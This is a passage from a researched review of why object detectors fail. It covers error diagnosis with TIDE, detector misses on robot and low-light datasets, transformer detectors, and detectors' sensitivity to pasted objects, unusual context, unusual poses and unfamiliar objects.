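Miller and colleagues found that the classifier was responsible for most of the misses that TIDE labelled as localisation errors, although the label suggests a fault in the component that adjusts boxes. TIDE assigned about 40 percent of each detector's misses to its two error types with badly placed boxes, but bad box regression caused at most 2.5 percent of misses.

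Suppose a detector predicts two boxes for a dog. The first has an IoU of 0.80 with the dog and a confidence of 0.6, and the second has an IoU of 0.45 and a confidence of 0.7. Because the boxes overlap, NMS keeps the more confident second box and deletes the first. The output contains a single "dog" box that fits too loosely to count as a correct detection. Someone reading the TIDE results might try to improve the box regressor, although it had already produced a good box. The same output can occur without NMS if the first box scores below the confidence threshold and the second scores above it.

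A detector's output also doesn't show why it missed an object. About half of all misses fell into TIDE's "missed" type, which combines objects that never had a proposal with objects that the classifier took for background. Miller and colleagues still recommend TIDE for comparing detectors, because it measures how much each type of error lowers AP and their method does not.

They also suggest that a region could trigger a warning if the region proposal network scores it highly but the detector reports no object there. In every one of Faster R-CNN's background misses, this network had proposed a box that fitted the object. They did not test such an alarm, and its value would depend on how often the network also scores empty regions highly.

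### Different causes on robots

Miller and colleagues ran the same analysis on three other collections. ExDark contains 7,363 low-light photographs from websites. iCubWorld shows books, bottles and cups from unusual angles, as a person turns each one in front of a humanoid robot's camera. SubT contains 5,384 images taken by robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest to find survivors, backpacks, ropes and other objects in tunnels and caves.

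| Collection | Missed by Faster R-CNN | Missed by RetinaNet | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 28.8% | 32.7% | Background |
| ExDark | 28.4% | 30.3% | Background |
| iCubWorld | 37.5% | 48.5% | Wrong category |
| SubT | 17.2% | 16.5% | Background |

On iCubWorld, confusion between categories caused about 56 percent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64 percent of RetinaNet's, compared with 12 and 10 percent on COCO. In these cases, the detectors located the turned objects but misnamed them. Miller and colleagues attribute this to training photographs that lacked such viewpoints, which would make it hard for the classifier to distinguish categories at those angles.

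Confusion between categories nearly disappeared underground, where background misses made up 82.8 percent of all misses for Faster R-CNN and 94.6 percent for RetinaNet. Eliminating every other cause would remove about 41 percent of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO, but only about 17 percent underground. A developer who used COCO to choose what to improve could waste much of the effort.

Darkness alone probably doesn't explain the underground result, because ExDark's images are also dark and its pattern of misses was close to COCO's. On ExDark, background caused 54.0 percent of Faster R-CNN's misses, and wrong categories caused 23.0 percent. Miller and colleagues suspect that ExDark resembles COCO because both contain pictures that people took and posted online, with similar framing and content.

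The SubT results are harder to compare with the others because those detectors were trained on about 28,000 images collected by the robot team, with a different list of objects, while the detectors in the other three tests were trained on COCO. That training may explain the low miss rates, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the scenes and categories changed too. The iCubWorld result is easier to interpret because the same COCO-trained detectors produced a different mix of failures there. In all four collections the two detectors had similar patterns of failure, so the images influenced the main cause of misses more than the choice between these two designs did.

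### Transformer detectors

Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet date from 2015 and 2017, and Miller and colleagues left transformer detectors for later work. DETR and its successors have no anchors, and most have no NMS, so some of the five causes have no direct equivalent. These detectors can still discard a well-placed box, because training pushes most object queries, which each output one box, toward low scores.

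Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, traced this to the one-to-one pairing of slots and labelled objects in training. Let P be the probability that a given slot will be the one paired with an object, and f the score it gives to there being an object at all. The expected classification penalty is

−P log f − w(1 − P) log(1 − f)

where w, often 0.1, reduces the weight of "no object" answers so that they do not dominate training. The penalty is lowest when

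f = P / (P + w(1 − P))

With w = 0.1, a slot should give a score of 1 if it is certain to be paired, 0.91 if it has an even chance, and 0.09 if it has a 1 percent chance. The best strategy is thus to use one confident slot for each object and push the other slots' scores towards zero.

The spare slots still learn to place their boxes well, since any of them might be paired with the object during training and be penalized for a bad box. On 4,000 COCO images, Park and colleagues found that the scores of unpaired slots clustered near zero, while their boxes often fitted objects closely. A low-scoring "person" box may therefore mark something ambiguous, such as a person on a billboard, or it may be a spare box on a pedestrian in plain view, and the output doesn't show which. The spare box does no harm if the main slot's score clears the operating threshold. Otherwise, the system misses the pedestrian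 despite having accurate boxes, much as in a background miss by Faster R-CNN.

Park and colleagues also propose a calibration measure that accounts for missed objects. It averages the error in predicted category probabilities over labelled objects, counting an object with no well-placed box as a full error. Researchers can use it to compare operating thresholds, whereas the usual measures give the best scores to thresholds that discard nearly all the boxes.

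A correct detection can also deteriorate as it passes through the decoder, the part of the transformer that refines the slots in several stages. *Enhanced Training of Query-Based Object Detection via Selective Query Recollection* (2022) compared the output of each stage with the final one. By its measure, correct detections from earlier stages got worse at rates of 50 percent in one model and 27 percent in another. If an oracle chose the best stage for each detection, AP would rise from 42.5 to 53.3. A deployed system couldn't make that choice without the labels, but the gap shows that the network had produced many better detections at earlier stages.

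*High-Frequency Semantics and Geometric Priors for End-to-End Detection Transformers* (2025) measured a fading rate of 34 percent on drone photographs. In one example, the score for a truck fell from 0.62 after the first stage to 0.06 after the second.

The later stages still help on average. *Order Matters* (2026) measured two DETR-type models after the fourth, fifth and sixth of their six stages. AP rose from 47.1 to 47.6 in one and from 49.1 to 50.0 in the other, while recall with up to 100 detections per image hardly changed. By the fourth stage, the models had found nearly all the objects they would find, and the remaining stages mostly improved the scores and removed competing detections.

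In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained additional networks to reconstruct the input photograph from DETR's features at four points: after the backbone, after the encoder (which combines features from across the image), after the decoder and at the final output. A bicycle that DETR missed was clear in the original photograph, faint in the first two reconstructions and absent from the last two. For false positives, the reconstructions instead looked more and more like a typical member of the wrong category.

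The researchers then examined 200 randomly chosen errors by eye. Evidence of the object faded in 92 of 100 misses, and features of the wrong object grew stronger in 97 of 100 false positives. These counts support the pattern but don't establish a cause. The researchers made the judgements themselves and report no comparable count for objects that DETR detected correctly. The reconstructions are also crude. DETR scored an AP of only 5 on images reconstructed from its own backbone features.

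Disabling parts of the network gives more direct evidence about what each part does. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) disabled half of the attention through which DETR's decoder reads the image features. Box accuracy fell by 26 percentage points, while classification stayed stable. Placing a box and naming its contents can therefore fail separately in DETR too. However, nobody has divided a transformer's misses by cause as fully as Miller and colleagues did for the older designs.

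### Error diagnosis in 2026

TIDE is still commonly used. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) applies it to vision-language models, which process both images and text. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that on drone photographs, missed objects still lower a recent YOLO variant's AP50 by 10.2 points and background errors lower it by 6.4.

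A detector can lose more points to localisation errors even when its boxes are no worse. *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) compares two models that outline objects with polygons. The newer model lost 9.1 points to localisation errors, against 8.7 for the older one, even though its outlines were better at strict thresholds. It detected more of the difficult objects, and some of these counted as localisation errors instead of misses.

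Sorting errors by type can also test a specific explanation for false positives. White blood cells look somewhat like early malaria parasites under a microscope, and researchers had long suspected that detectors confused the two. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji, Obasi and colleagues, 2026) compared a YOLOv12 model trained to find only parasites with one trained to find both parasites and white blood cells. In each model, about 95 percent of false positives were background errors, and none were classification errors.

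For the parasite-only model, that result proves nothing by itself, because TIDE would count a box on a white cell as background when the model has no white-cell category. The two-category model could have revealed confusion between parasites and white cells, but did not. The parasite-only model's false positives lay on average 648 pixels from the nearest white cell, the same as its correct detections, which is further evidence against such confusion. Adeniji and colleagues attribute the false positives to stain debris and perhaps unlabelled parasites, but TIDE can't distinguish between the two.

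Totals for each error type can also hide differences in which objects two detectors miss. In *Differences in Detection*, Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026) compared two versions of Mask R-CNN with different backbones, matching their detections to the same COCO labels object by object. The model with the lower AP and recall still found objects that the other missed. In a separate test, some objects that a model had missed in clean photographs appeared in its output after the researchers added noise.

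Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, trained a program to predict the TIDE error type of each box. It makes these predictions from the detector's internal features and output and the box's size and position, without labels for the image. Adding the internal features improved the predictions in 15 of 16 tests. The gain was consistent for background, duplicate and localisation errors, but classification errors became easier to identify in only 2 of the 16. The method examines only boxes the detector outputs, so it leaves out objects the detector misses entirely.

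They used the predictions to choose which images people should label next, giving more weight to errors that lowered AP more. In a direct comparison, the detector made more errors on images chosen for their unusual features, but training on those images improved it less, by 0.3 points on driving scenes and 0.6 on COCO. The new method beat random selection in three of four longer runs, but the difference was clear in only two.

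## Familiar objects in unexpected places and poses

COCO's photographs mostly show objects in their usual surroundings and orientations, and detectors depend on this more than is apparent from their scores. In the iCubWorld test, for example, detectors trained on COCO often misnamed cups and bottles that a robot's camera filmed from odd angles. Other researchers have deliberately moved, turned and resized familiar objects. Some tested only image classifiers, which don't have to find the object, so those results apply only partly to detectors.

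### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, following its labelled outline, and pasted it into a photograph of a living room. They then slid the elephant around the room and ran a detector at each position. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, scored 43 on COCO, which probably made it one of the strongest available at the time. They observed three effects:

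- The elephant came and went. The detector missed it at many positions, and its confidence changed sharply between positions.
- The elephant changed identity. At one position the detector labelled it a chair.
- Other objects changed too, including some that the elephant did not overlap. A cup and a book disappeared from the output at some positions, and a chair became a couch.

Similar errors occurred with randomly chosen pairs of photographs and with weaker detectors. For example, when a keyboard was added to a picture of hot dogs, a detector labelled one partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut.

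To measure how often other detections changed, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 29 photographs and moved the pasted object five pixels at a time. At each position, they paired detections from before and after the pasting that had the same category and overlapped best. They then calculated a match score, leaving the pasted object out of the count:

match score = total IoU of the pairs ÷ the larger of the two numbers of detections

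A score of 1 means nothing else changed. A position counts as affected if its score falls below a chosen threshold. Suppose a detector reports ten objects and the pasted object makes four of them disappear. If the other six keep their boxes, the score is 0.6, so the position doesn't count as affected at a threshold of 0.5.

| Positions included | Threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
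| All | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers nothing | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

Most of the effect came from the pasted object covering other objects. At a threshold of 0.5, other detections changed at 20.6 percent of all positions, but at only 4.5 percent when the pasted object covered nothing. Changed labels alone explain little of this, since the overall rate fell only to 15.9 percent when the researchers ignored categories. These rates are rough because they come from 29 photographs, but even 4.5 percent needs an explanation, since the pixels of the affected objects had not changed.

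### How a distant object can change a detection

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that feature interference causes most of these effects. A detector identifies an object from the features in a rectangular region, which also includes anything else inside the rectangle. Each feature also depends on pixels well outside the rectangle, so an elephant on the other side of a table can alter the features the detector uses to identify a cup.

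They demonstrated this with an image in which YOLOv3 had labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. First they blacked out everything outside the cat's box, and the label stayed "zebra". Then they also blacked out every pixel inside the box that did not belong to the cat, and the label became "cat". Finally they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". Pixels that were not part of the cat had changed its label, whether they were inside or outside the box. However, this was a single image, and a cat surrounded by black or by noise is unlike anything in the training photographs.

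Non-maximum suppression (NMS) could also spread the effect of a pasted object across the image. Suppose three boxes of the same category, A, B and C, are in a row, where A overlaps B and B overlaps C. If A has the highest score and B the next highest, NMS keeps A and deletes B, and C survives because it doesn't overlap A. If a pasted object partly hides the object in A and the detector no longer reports A, NMS keeps B and deletes C, although the pasted object is nowhere near C. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed such chain reactions but did not measure how often they occur. They can't occur in detectors that run without NMS.

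A third possible cause is that detectors respond differently to the same object after a small shift. If an object moves by exactly the 16 pixels between Faster R-CNN's grid cells, its features can shift by one cell and otherwise stay much the same. If it moves by five pixels, each cell covers a slightly different part of the object, and the features change. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite work by Azulay and Weiss, who found that small shifts can change a network's output dramatically. This could explain why the elephant flickered between nearby positions, but not the disappearance of the cup, which did not move.

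Detectors may also learn which objects usually appear together. Some pairs, such as an elephant and a book, may never appear in the same COCO photograph. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider it unreasonable to require a training set to include every combination. COCO's 80 categories form 3,160 pairs, and the objects in each pair can vary in position and size.

Detectors also made errors when objects were copied to new places within the same photograph, so an unfamiliar pair of categories is not needed to cause errors. A cow's foot was labeled a "remote" when it was near a television, and the base of a partly covered plant was labeled a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby. Learned context may still play a role, since both mistakes suit the objects nearby. The pasting itself may also be to blame, because a copy has the same kind of cut edges as an object from another photograph.

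### Testing the effect of pasting

Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves raised the objection that cutting along an outline leaves an abrupt border that rarely occurs in real photographs. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) helps separate the effect of pasting from that of an unsuitable scene. It compares people with a version of Faster R-CNN that was given the correct box and only had to name the object inside. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then typed a word for the object. The table gives the share of correct answers for the largest objects.

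| Picture | People | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Object with minimal surroundings | 77.4% | 64.6% |
| Object pasted into a suitable scene | 70.7% | 64.3% |
| Object pasted into an unsuitable scene | 59.0% | 55.0% |

Pasting an object into a suitable scene lowered accuracy by 18 points for people and 7 for Faster R-CNN. Some of that loss may come from the object's wrong size relative to the scene, as well as from its pasted edges. Using an unsuitable scene lowered accuracy by a further 12 points for people and 9 for Faster R-CNN. The objection that pasting itself causes the errors is therefore partly right, but context also has an effect.

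People were also worse at naming objects in the wrong setting than objects with hardly any setting. For the smallest objects, their accuracy fell from 56.0 percent in the original photographs to 5.9 percent in unsuitable scenes. In a test with simulated apartments, Bomatter and colleagues found that people did worse when an object floated 25 centimetres above its support or was two to four times its normal size. All these results are for brief glimpses. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite older research showing that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time.

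Another way to avoid pasted edges is to use unaltered photographs. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, sorted COCO validation images by whether an object appeared with its usual companions. They measured how strongly two categories a and b go together with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] ÷ −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of training images that contain category a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. NPMI ranges from −1 (never together) to 1 (always together), and is 0 if the two categories appear together as often as chance predicts. For example, if two categories each appear in 10 percent of images, chance predicts that 1 percent of images will contain both. If 5 percent contain both, their NPMI is 0.54. Toasters have a high NPMI with microwaves and a low one with cars.

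Every type of model that Gairola and colleagues tested scored lower when objects appeared in unusual combinations. The gap was 5.4 points for Co-DINO, a DETR-type detector, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, which they tested as a classifier. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pre-training data did not help. The photographs were unaltered, so editing can't explain these gaps. But photographs of unusual combinations may differ in other ways, such as how large or how hidden the objects are.

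Because many combinations never occur in COCO, Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 artificial scenes. They then retrained models on images with objects pasted next to things they rarely appear with. This reduced the gap by up to 23.0 points on the artificial scenes but by at most 1.6 on COCO photographs, so success on generated images may be weak evidence of success on real ones.

### Moved objects and new backgrounds in 2026

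Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) repeated this kind of test in *ContextShift* with five detectors, including YOLO26 and RF-DETR. They moved, rotated or resized one object within its own photograph and used an image-editing network to fill the hole it left. They discarded cases in which the object overlapped another object or left the frame.

Moving an object did little harm, with the detectors keeping an average of 94 percent of their AP at an IoU threshold of 0.50. They kept 81 percent when the object shrank and 57 percent when it rotated, and misses roughly doubled in both cases. Enlarging the object improved the results slightly. The test of position was much gentler than putting an elephant in a living room, because the object stayed in its original scene and covered nothing.

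Changing the background hurt performance more. Zlotnikov and colleagues took 1,079 photographs that each contained one labelled object and placed the object against other backgrounds. Misses rose by 90 percent for Deformable DETR and by 227 percent for Faster R-CNN, with the other three detectors in between. False positives fell by 33 to 61 percent. Much of the rise in misses did not show up in average precision (AP), because the researchers counted misses at an operating threshold of 0.25, while AP covers all thresholds. YOLO26, for example, kept 93 percent of its AP even though its misses rose by 159 percent.

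Detectors did best when the background's association with the object, again measured by NPMI, was moderate, and worse when it was very weak or very strong. Unsuitable backgrounds are therefore not the whole problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues report the same pattern in unaltered COCO photographs, so the editing is unlikely to have caused it. They suggest that a very typical scene creates specific expectations that the object may not meet, but this explanation is tentative.

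They also suggest that the detectors failed to form a suitable candidate box. That would differ from what Miller and colleagues found for ordinary COCO photographs, where most missed objects had a well-placed box that the classifier rejected.

### Generated objects on the road

Image generators can now paint an object into a photograph and blend it with its surroundings, a technique called inpainting. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) used it to make 97,722 altered COCO images. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used it to look for blind spots in detectors that should recognise almost anything.

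One study used 179 street photographs, each with one labelled object, such as a toy, lying on the road. It replaced these objects with strange hybrids generated from random combinations of up to four dictionary words. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, did best overall. With the query "object", it missed 14 percent of the real objects and 16 percent of the generated ones. With "something on the street", it missed 44 percent of the real objects and 54 percent of the generated ones.

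The same scenes repeatedly produced misses. Mütze and colleagues made four sets of generated images with different settings and counted the misses in each scene. The counts from any two sets correlated at 0.90 or higher, although the objects differed. They correlated less strongly with misses of the real objects, at between 0.44 and 0.61. At this stage, however, every object in a given scene was in the same place, so either the scene or the position could have caused the misses.

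To separate the effect of an object's location from that of its kind, the researchers chose several scenes and made 2,000 versions of each, with random objects at random places on the road. Misses clustered in particular areas. Grounding DINO had blind spots even in scenes where it had previously found nearly everything, and it did well in some areas of scenes where it had previously missed nearly everything. Misses still clustered when the researchers painted in only robots. They conclude that location matters more than the kind of object.

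The blind spots moved when the researchers changed the scene, the query or the detector, so no one part of the frame is always unsafe. This conclusion rests mainly on maps of where misses occurred, and the researchers did not estimate how much each factor contributes. Lighting and road surface also vary along a street, so differences between locations may not be due to position alone. In the random-placement test, every object filled a space of about 100 by 130 pixels, so objects far down the road would have looked too large for their distance.

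Artificial edges could also distort this study by making generated objects too easy to find. In small tests with Grounding DINO, Mütze and colleagues replaced the objects with plain ovals, and the detector reported 175 of 179 white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones. But it reported only 1 of 16 patches copied from elsewhere on the road, and none of 21 places where the generator had painted in empty road. Edges without a visible object rarely triggered a detection. A conspicuous outline may still have helped the detector find the generated objects, in which case its true miss rate for such objects would be higher.

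### Unusual poses

Most of the early evidence on poses comes from classifiers. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, at random angles, positions and distances. Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, named 83 percent of ordinary views correctly. For the median object, it was right in only 3.09 percent of the random poses. Rotating an object by eight to ten degrees could be enough to make a correct answer wrong.

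The 3 percent figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the random poses included objects that were far away or very close to the camera. Most of the classifier's correct answers were for nearer objects. Some of its errors would still puzzle a person, such as failing to recognise a school bus lying on its side or seen from close up.

Alcorn and colleagues also tested a detector, YOLOv3, on 13 of the objects. It labelled 93.8 percent of ordinary views correctly, compared with 81.0 percent of random poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got right and 24.5 percent of poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong. The researchers chose this last group because Inception-v3 had failed on it, so 24.5 percent is not the detector's accuracy on unusual poses in general. The low score does show that the two networks shared many weaknesses, despite different designs, training photographs and tasks.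 Results ranged from 0.3 percent for the school bus to 70 percent for a pair of jeans.

Adding strange poses to the training images reduced errors on the objects shown in them but did little for other objects from the same categories. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet, an older classifier, on random poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate fell from 99.7 to 6.7 percent on new poses of those objects, but only from 99.8 to 89.2 percent on other objects from the same categories.

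Later classifiers improved but still lost accuracy on objects in unusual poses. Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, tested 38 of them on 27,540 rendered images of 17 objects. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points when an object was not upright, and was lowest at a rotation of about 90 degrees. The best network, trained on 300 million images, lost only 14.5 points. On real objects filmed by people walking around them, the average loss was 5.2 points, probably because people rarely film objects from unusual angles, such as a chair from below.

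Weaker networks recognized rotated objects better when the background stayed upright, whereas the best networks did better when the background rotated too. Abbas and Deny infer that weaker networks used the upright background as a clue, while the mismatch between object and background interfered with recognition in the stronger ones.

In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested detectors and classifiers on real photographs. They searched the web for ten kinds of object in unusual conditions, with queries such as "car+hotdog", and kept photographs that were unusual in only one respect. For poses, they also arranged the images so that no pose appeared in both the training and test sets. The classifier received cropped objects, so it did not have to find them.

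| Test images | Faster R-CNN (mAP) | ResNet-50 classifier (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.6 | 83.9% |
| Unusual pose | 30.4 | 76.1% |
| Unusual context | 27.0 | 65.1% |
| Unusual pose and context | 7.6 | 43.5% |

Unusual poses lowered the detector's score by a quarter and the classifier's by only a tenth, although mAP and accuracy are not directly comparable. Unusual contexts lowered both scores more than unusual poses did. For the detector, the combination was worse than the separate losses would suggest. If an unusual pose leaves 75 percent of its score and an unusual context leaves 67 percent, both together should leave about half, or a score of 20, but the detector scored 7.6. Replacing the backbones with transformers made no clear difference to robustness.

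People handle unusual poses very well if they have time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed rendered objects on a plain background to 24 people, who chose between two names for each object. With unlimited time, participants identified 98.9 percent of the rotated objects, taking about two seconds per object. They identified 88.4 percent after seeing the object for 150 milliseconds and 69.8 percent after 40 milliseconds. Five image classifiers averaged 67.1 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

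Another classifier had already failed on nearly half of the rotated images, which puts networks at a disadvantage. On the remaining rotated images, the five classifiers averaged 80.0 percent and people were still almost perfect. Vision-language models varied widely on the full set of rotated images, from 62.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 84.8 for GPT-4o and 97.7 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was close to the human result. Newer models have since replaced all three. None of the three had to locate the object, which a detector must do.

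People who saw the images only briefly had similar accuracy to the classifiers, but tended to fail on different images. The classifiers labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, which Ollikka and colleagues attribute to the shape of the stretcher's legs. Most people recognised the stretcher even at a glance. They had more trouble with jellyfish, whose overall shape resembles a lampshade. The classifiers recognised the jellyfish, perhaps from the pattern on their bodies.

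## Confident mistakes about unfamiliar objects

A shark, unlike a cup filmed from an odd angle, belongs to none of COCO's 80 categories. A detector trained on COCO should therefore treat it as background and report nothing. One leading detector instead labeled a shark an airplane with a confidence above 0.8.

### Why the confidence score gives no warning

In Faster R-CNN, the classifier computes a raw score s for every category and for background, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

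p(c) = exp(s(c)) ÷ Σ exp(s(k)), where the sum runs over all categories and background

The class probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the gaps between raw scores. Suppose a horse gets raw scores of 12 for "horse", 8 for "cow" and 7 for background, which gives "horse" a probability of 0.98. If a giraffe gets 6, 2 and 1, the detector also gives "horse" a probability of 0.98, although all three raw scores are much lower. The giraffe resembles a horse far more than a cow or background, but it may not resemble a horse closely.

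Many one-stage and transformer detectors score each category separately, so they can give an unfamiliar object a low score in every category. Training doesn't ensure that they do, because the network only learns to separate a category such as horses from the other things in the training photographs. COCO's photographs contain objects outside its 80 categories, which count as background, but so few of the photographs are underwater that a detector can hardly learn from them to ignore sharks.

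Object detectors can confidently mislabel objects from categories they were not trained on. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) show a Faster R-CNN model with no giraffe category labeling a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. They argue that nothing in training makes such a detector's later layers preserve the features that distinguish a giraffe from a horse.

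To test this, they measured how well the features at each layer separated known objects from unknown ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50 percent is chance. For a detector trained on PASCAL VOC's 20 categories, AUROC was 93.0 percent at the end of the backbone, 60.2 percent in the first layer of the classifier and 76.9 percent for the final raw scores. The backbone's features contained evidence that an object was unfamiliar, but much of it no longer showed in the layers that produce the confidence score. A method trained on the features in those layers might still recover some of it.

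### Natural Adversarial Objects

In 2021, Lau and colleagues collected mistakes of this kind in a test set called Natural Adversarial Objects (NAO). The images are "natural" in that they are unedited photographs, taken from OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million training images with labels for 600 categories. The researchers ran EfficientDet-D7, a one-stage detector trained on COCO, on these images. They kept images in which a box with a confidence above 0.8 either gave a labelled object the wrong category or matched no labelled object. They ignored missed objects, which were too common to be informative. This left 43,860 candidate images.

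Many of the apparent errors may not have been errors, because OpenImages labels are incomplete. In a photograph with a labelled pig and an unlabelled horse, for example, a correct "horse" box would look like a false positive. Five people therefore checked each image to decide whether the label or the detector was right and whether the box fitted, settling disagreements by majority vote. They also rejected objects that were blurred, partly hidden or only depicted, as on a billboard. Only 7,934 images, or 18.1 percent, passed. Other annotators then drew boxes around every object in these images that belonged to COCO's 80 categories, and a second group reviewed the boxes. This produced 9,943 labelled objects.

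In most of the remaining errors, the object looked somewhat like the reported category but differed from it in function, size or setting. EfficientDet-D7 labelled coins as clocks, moths as umbrellas, fish as birds, tigers as zebras and rhinoceroses as elephants. Coins and clocks are both round and often metallic, with characters near the rim. Some of the mislabelled objects did belong to a COCO category, such as a car that the detector labelled a motorcycle.

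Lau and colleagues then tested seven detectors on NAO. The last column leaves out false positives that match an object outside the 80 categories. YOLOv3's COCO score comes from the test images, and the other detectors' COCO scores come from the validation images.

| Detector | COCO | NAO | Drop | NAO, unlisted objects ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 75% | 26.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 70% | 29.6 |
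| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 71% | 25.4 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 72% | 19.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 60% | 24.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 70% | 17.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 36% | 22.8 |

Unlisted objects account for only part of the drop in score. Ignoring them restores 13.0 of the 39.8 points EfficientDet-D7 lost, which still leaves it at half its COCO score.

EfficientDet-D7 was bound to score badly, because Lau and colleagues had selected photographs on which it failed. The other detectors better show how hard the images are. All of them except Faster R-CNN lost between 60 and 72 percent of their scores, so most of the difficulty is not specific to one model. EfficientDet-D7 beats EfficientDet-D4 by 4.1 points on COCO but trails it by 1.4 on NAO, so the selection did put it at some disadvantage. The other detectors are not fully independent checks, since they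 were all trained on COCO and two share EfficientDet-D7's design.

Lau and colleagues conclude that newer and more accurate detectors are no more robust, pointing to the small drop for Faster R-CNN. But that model's COCO score looks too low. Mask R-CNN is a version of Faster R-CNN, and the two models in the table are almost the same size, yet Mask R-CNN scores 37.9 on COCO and Faster R-CNN scores 21.2. If the correct COCO score for this Faster R-CNN model is about 37, its score also fell by more than 60 percent. The three detectors with the highest COCO scores also all belong to the family that the selection penalised.

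NAO's 7,934 images are about 0.4 percent of the collection they came from. NAO was not designed to measure how often detectors make confident mistakes, and this figure is probably an underestimate because the human checks removed every blurred or partly hidden object.

None of the seven detectors is current. A more recent test, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), avoids NAO's selection problem by choosing photographs for their content rather than for a detector's errors. Its 1,000 photographs show things that resemble PASCAL VOC's categories but do not belong to them. A YOLOv10 model trained on PASCAL VOC should have detected nothing in them, but it produced 946 detections at an operating threshold of 0.25.

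### Texture, parts and shortcuts

Lau and colleagues attribute the errors on NAO largely to local texture. They took the boxes that EfficientDet-D7 had predicted, swapped random patches inside each box three times, and ran the detector again. They repeated this ten times for each box. The swaps made objects hard to recognise by shape, but the detector's confidence changed only modestly on average. In one example, it still labelled a shark as an airplane after they rearranged the patches.

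This would be a case of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that works on the benchmark but does not define the category. A tail fin against plain blue is good evidence of an airplane in COCO, but relying on it can cause mistakes in underwater pictures.

The texture explanation comes from research on classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People usually named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), a standard ResNet-50 classifier chooses the texture in 70 to 80 percent of such trials. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes related work by Hoak and McDaniel, who showed classifiers plain textures. Some of the answers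 made sense, such as "waffle iron" for a waffle pattern, but others, such as "shower curtain" for polka dots, probably reflected the training photographs.

Later studies have challenged the experiment with mixed images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture often covered the background as well as the object and included recognisable pieces of shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that when other researchers removed the texture from the background, models appeared to rely more on shape, although the shapes had not changed. The textures may also have been hard to recognise. In a user study for *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people scored 0.73 at identifying the shapes from the original test but 0.29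 for the textures.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs instead of using mixed images. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83 percent when they cut the image into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape but leaves parts such as a wheel or an ear largely intact. With a grid twice as fine, which breaks up those parts too, it kept only 28 percent, while a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62 percent and people kept 76 percent. These classifiers thus depended mainly on local shape, and modern training reduced that dependence.

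This weakens the texture explanation for NAO. Swapping a few patches resembles the coarse shuffle more than the fine one, and a patch may contain a whole fin. The test shows that EfficientDet-D7 could detect objects without relying on how their parts were arranged, but it cannot distinguish reliance on texture from reliance on the parts themselves. Lau and colleagues mention both texture and parts when they discuss the shark.

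### Why background seemed not to matter

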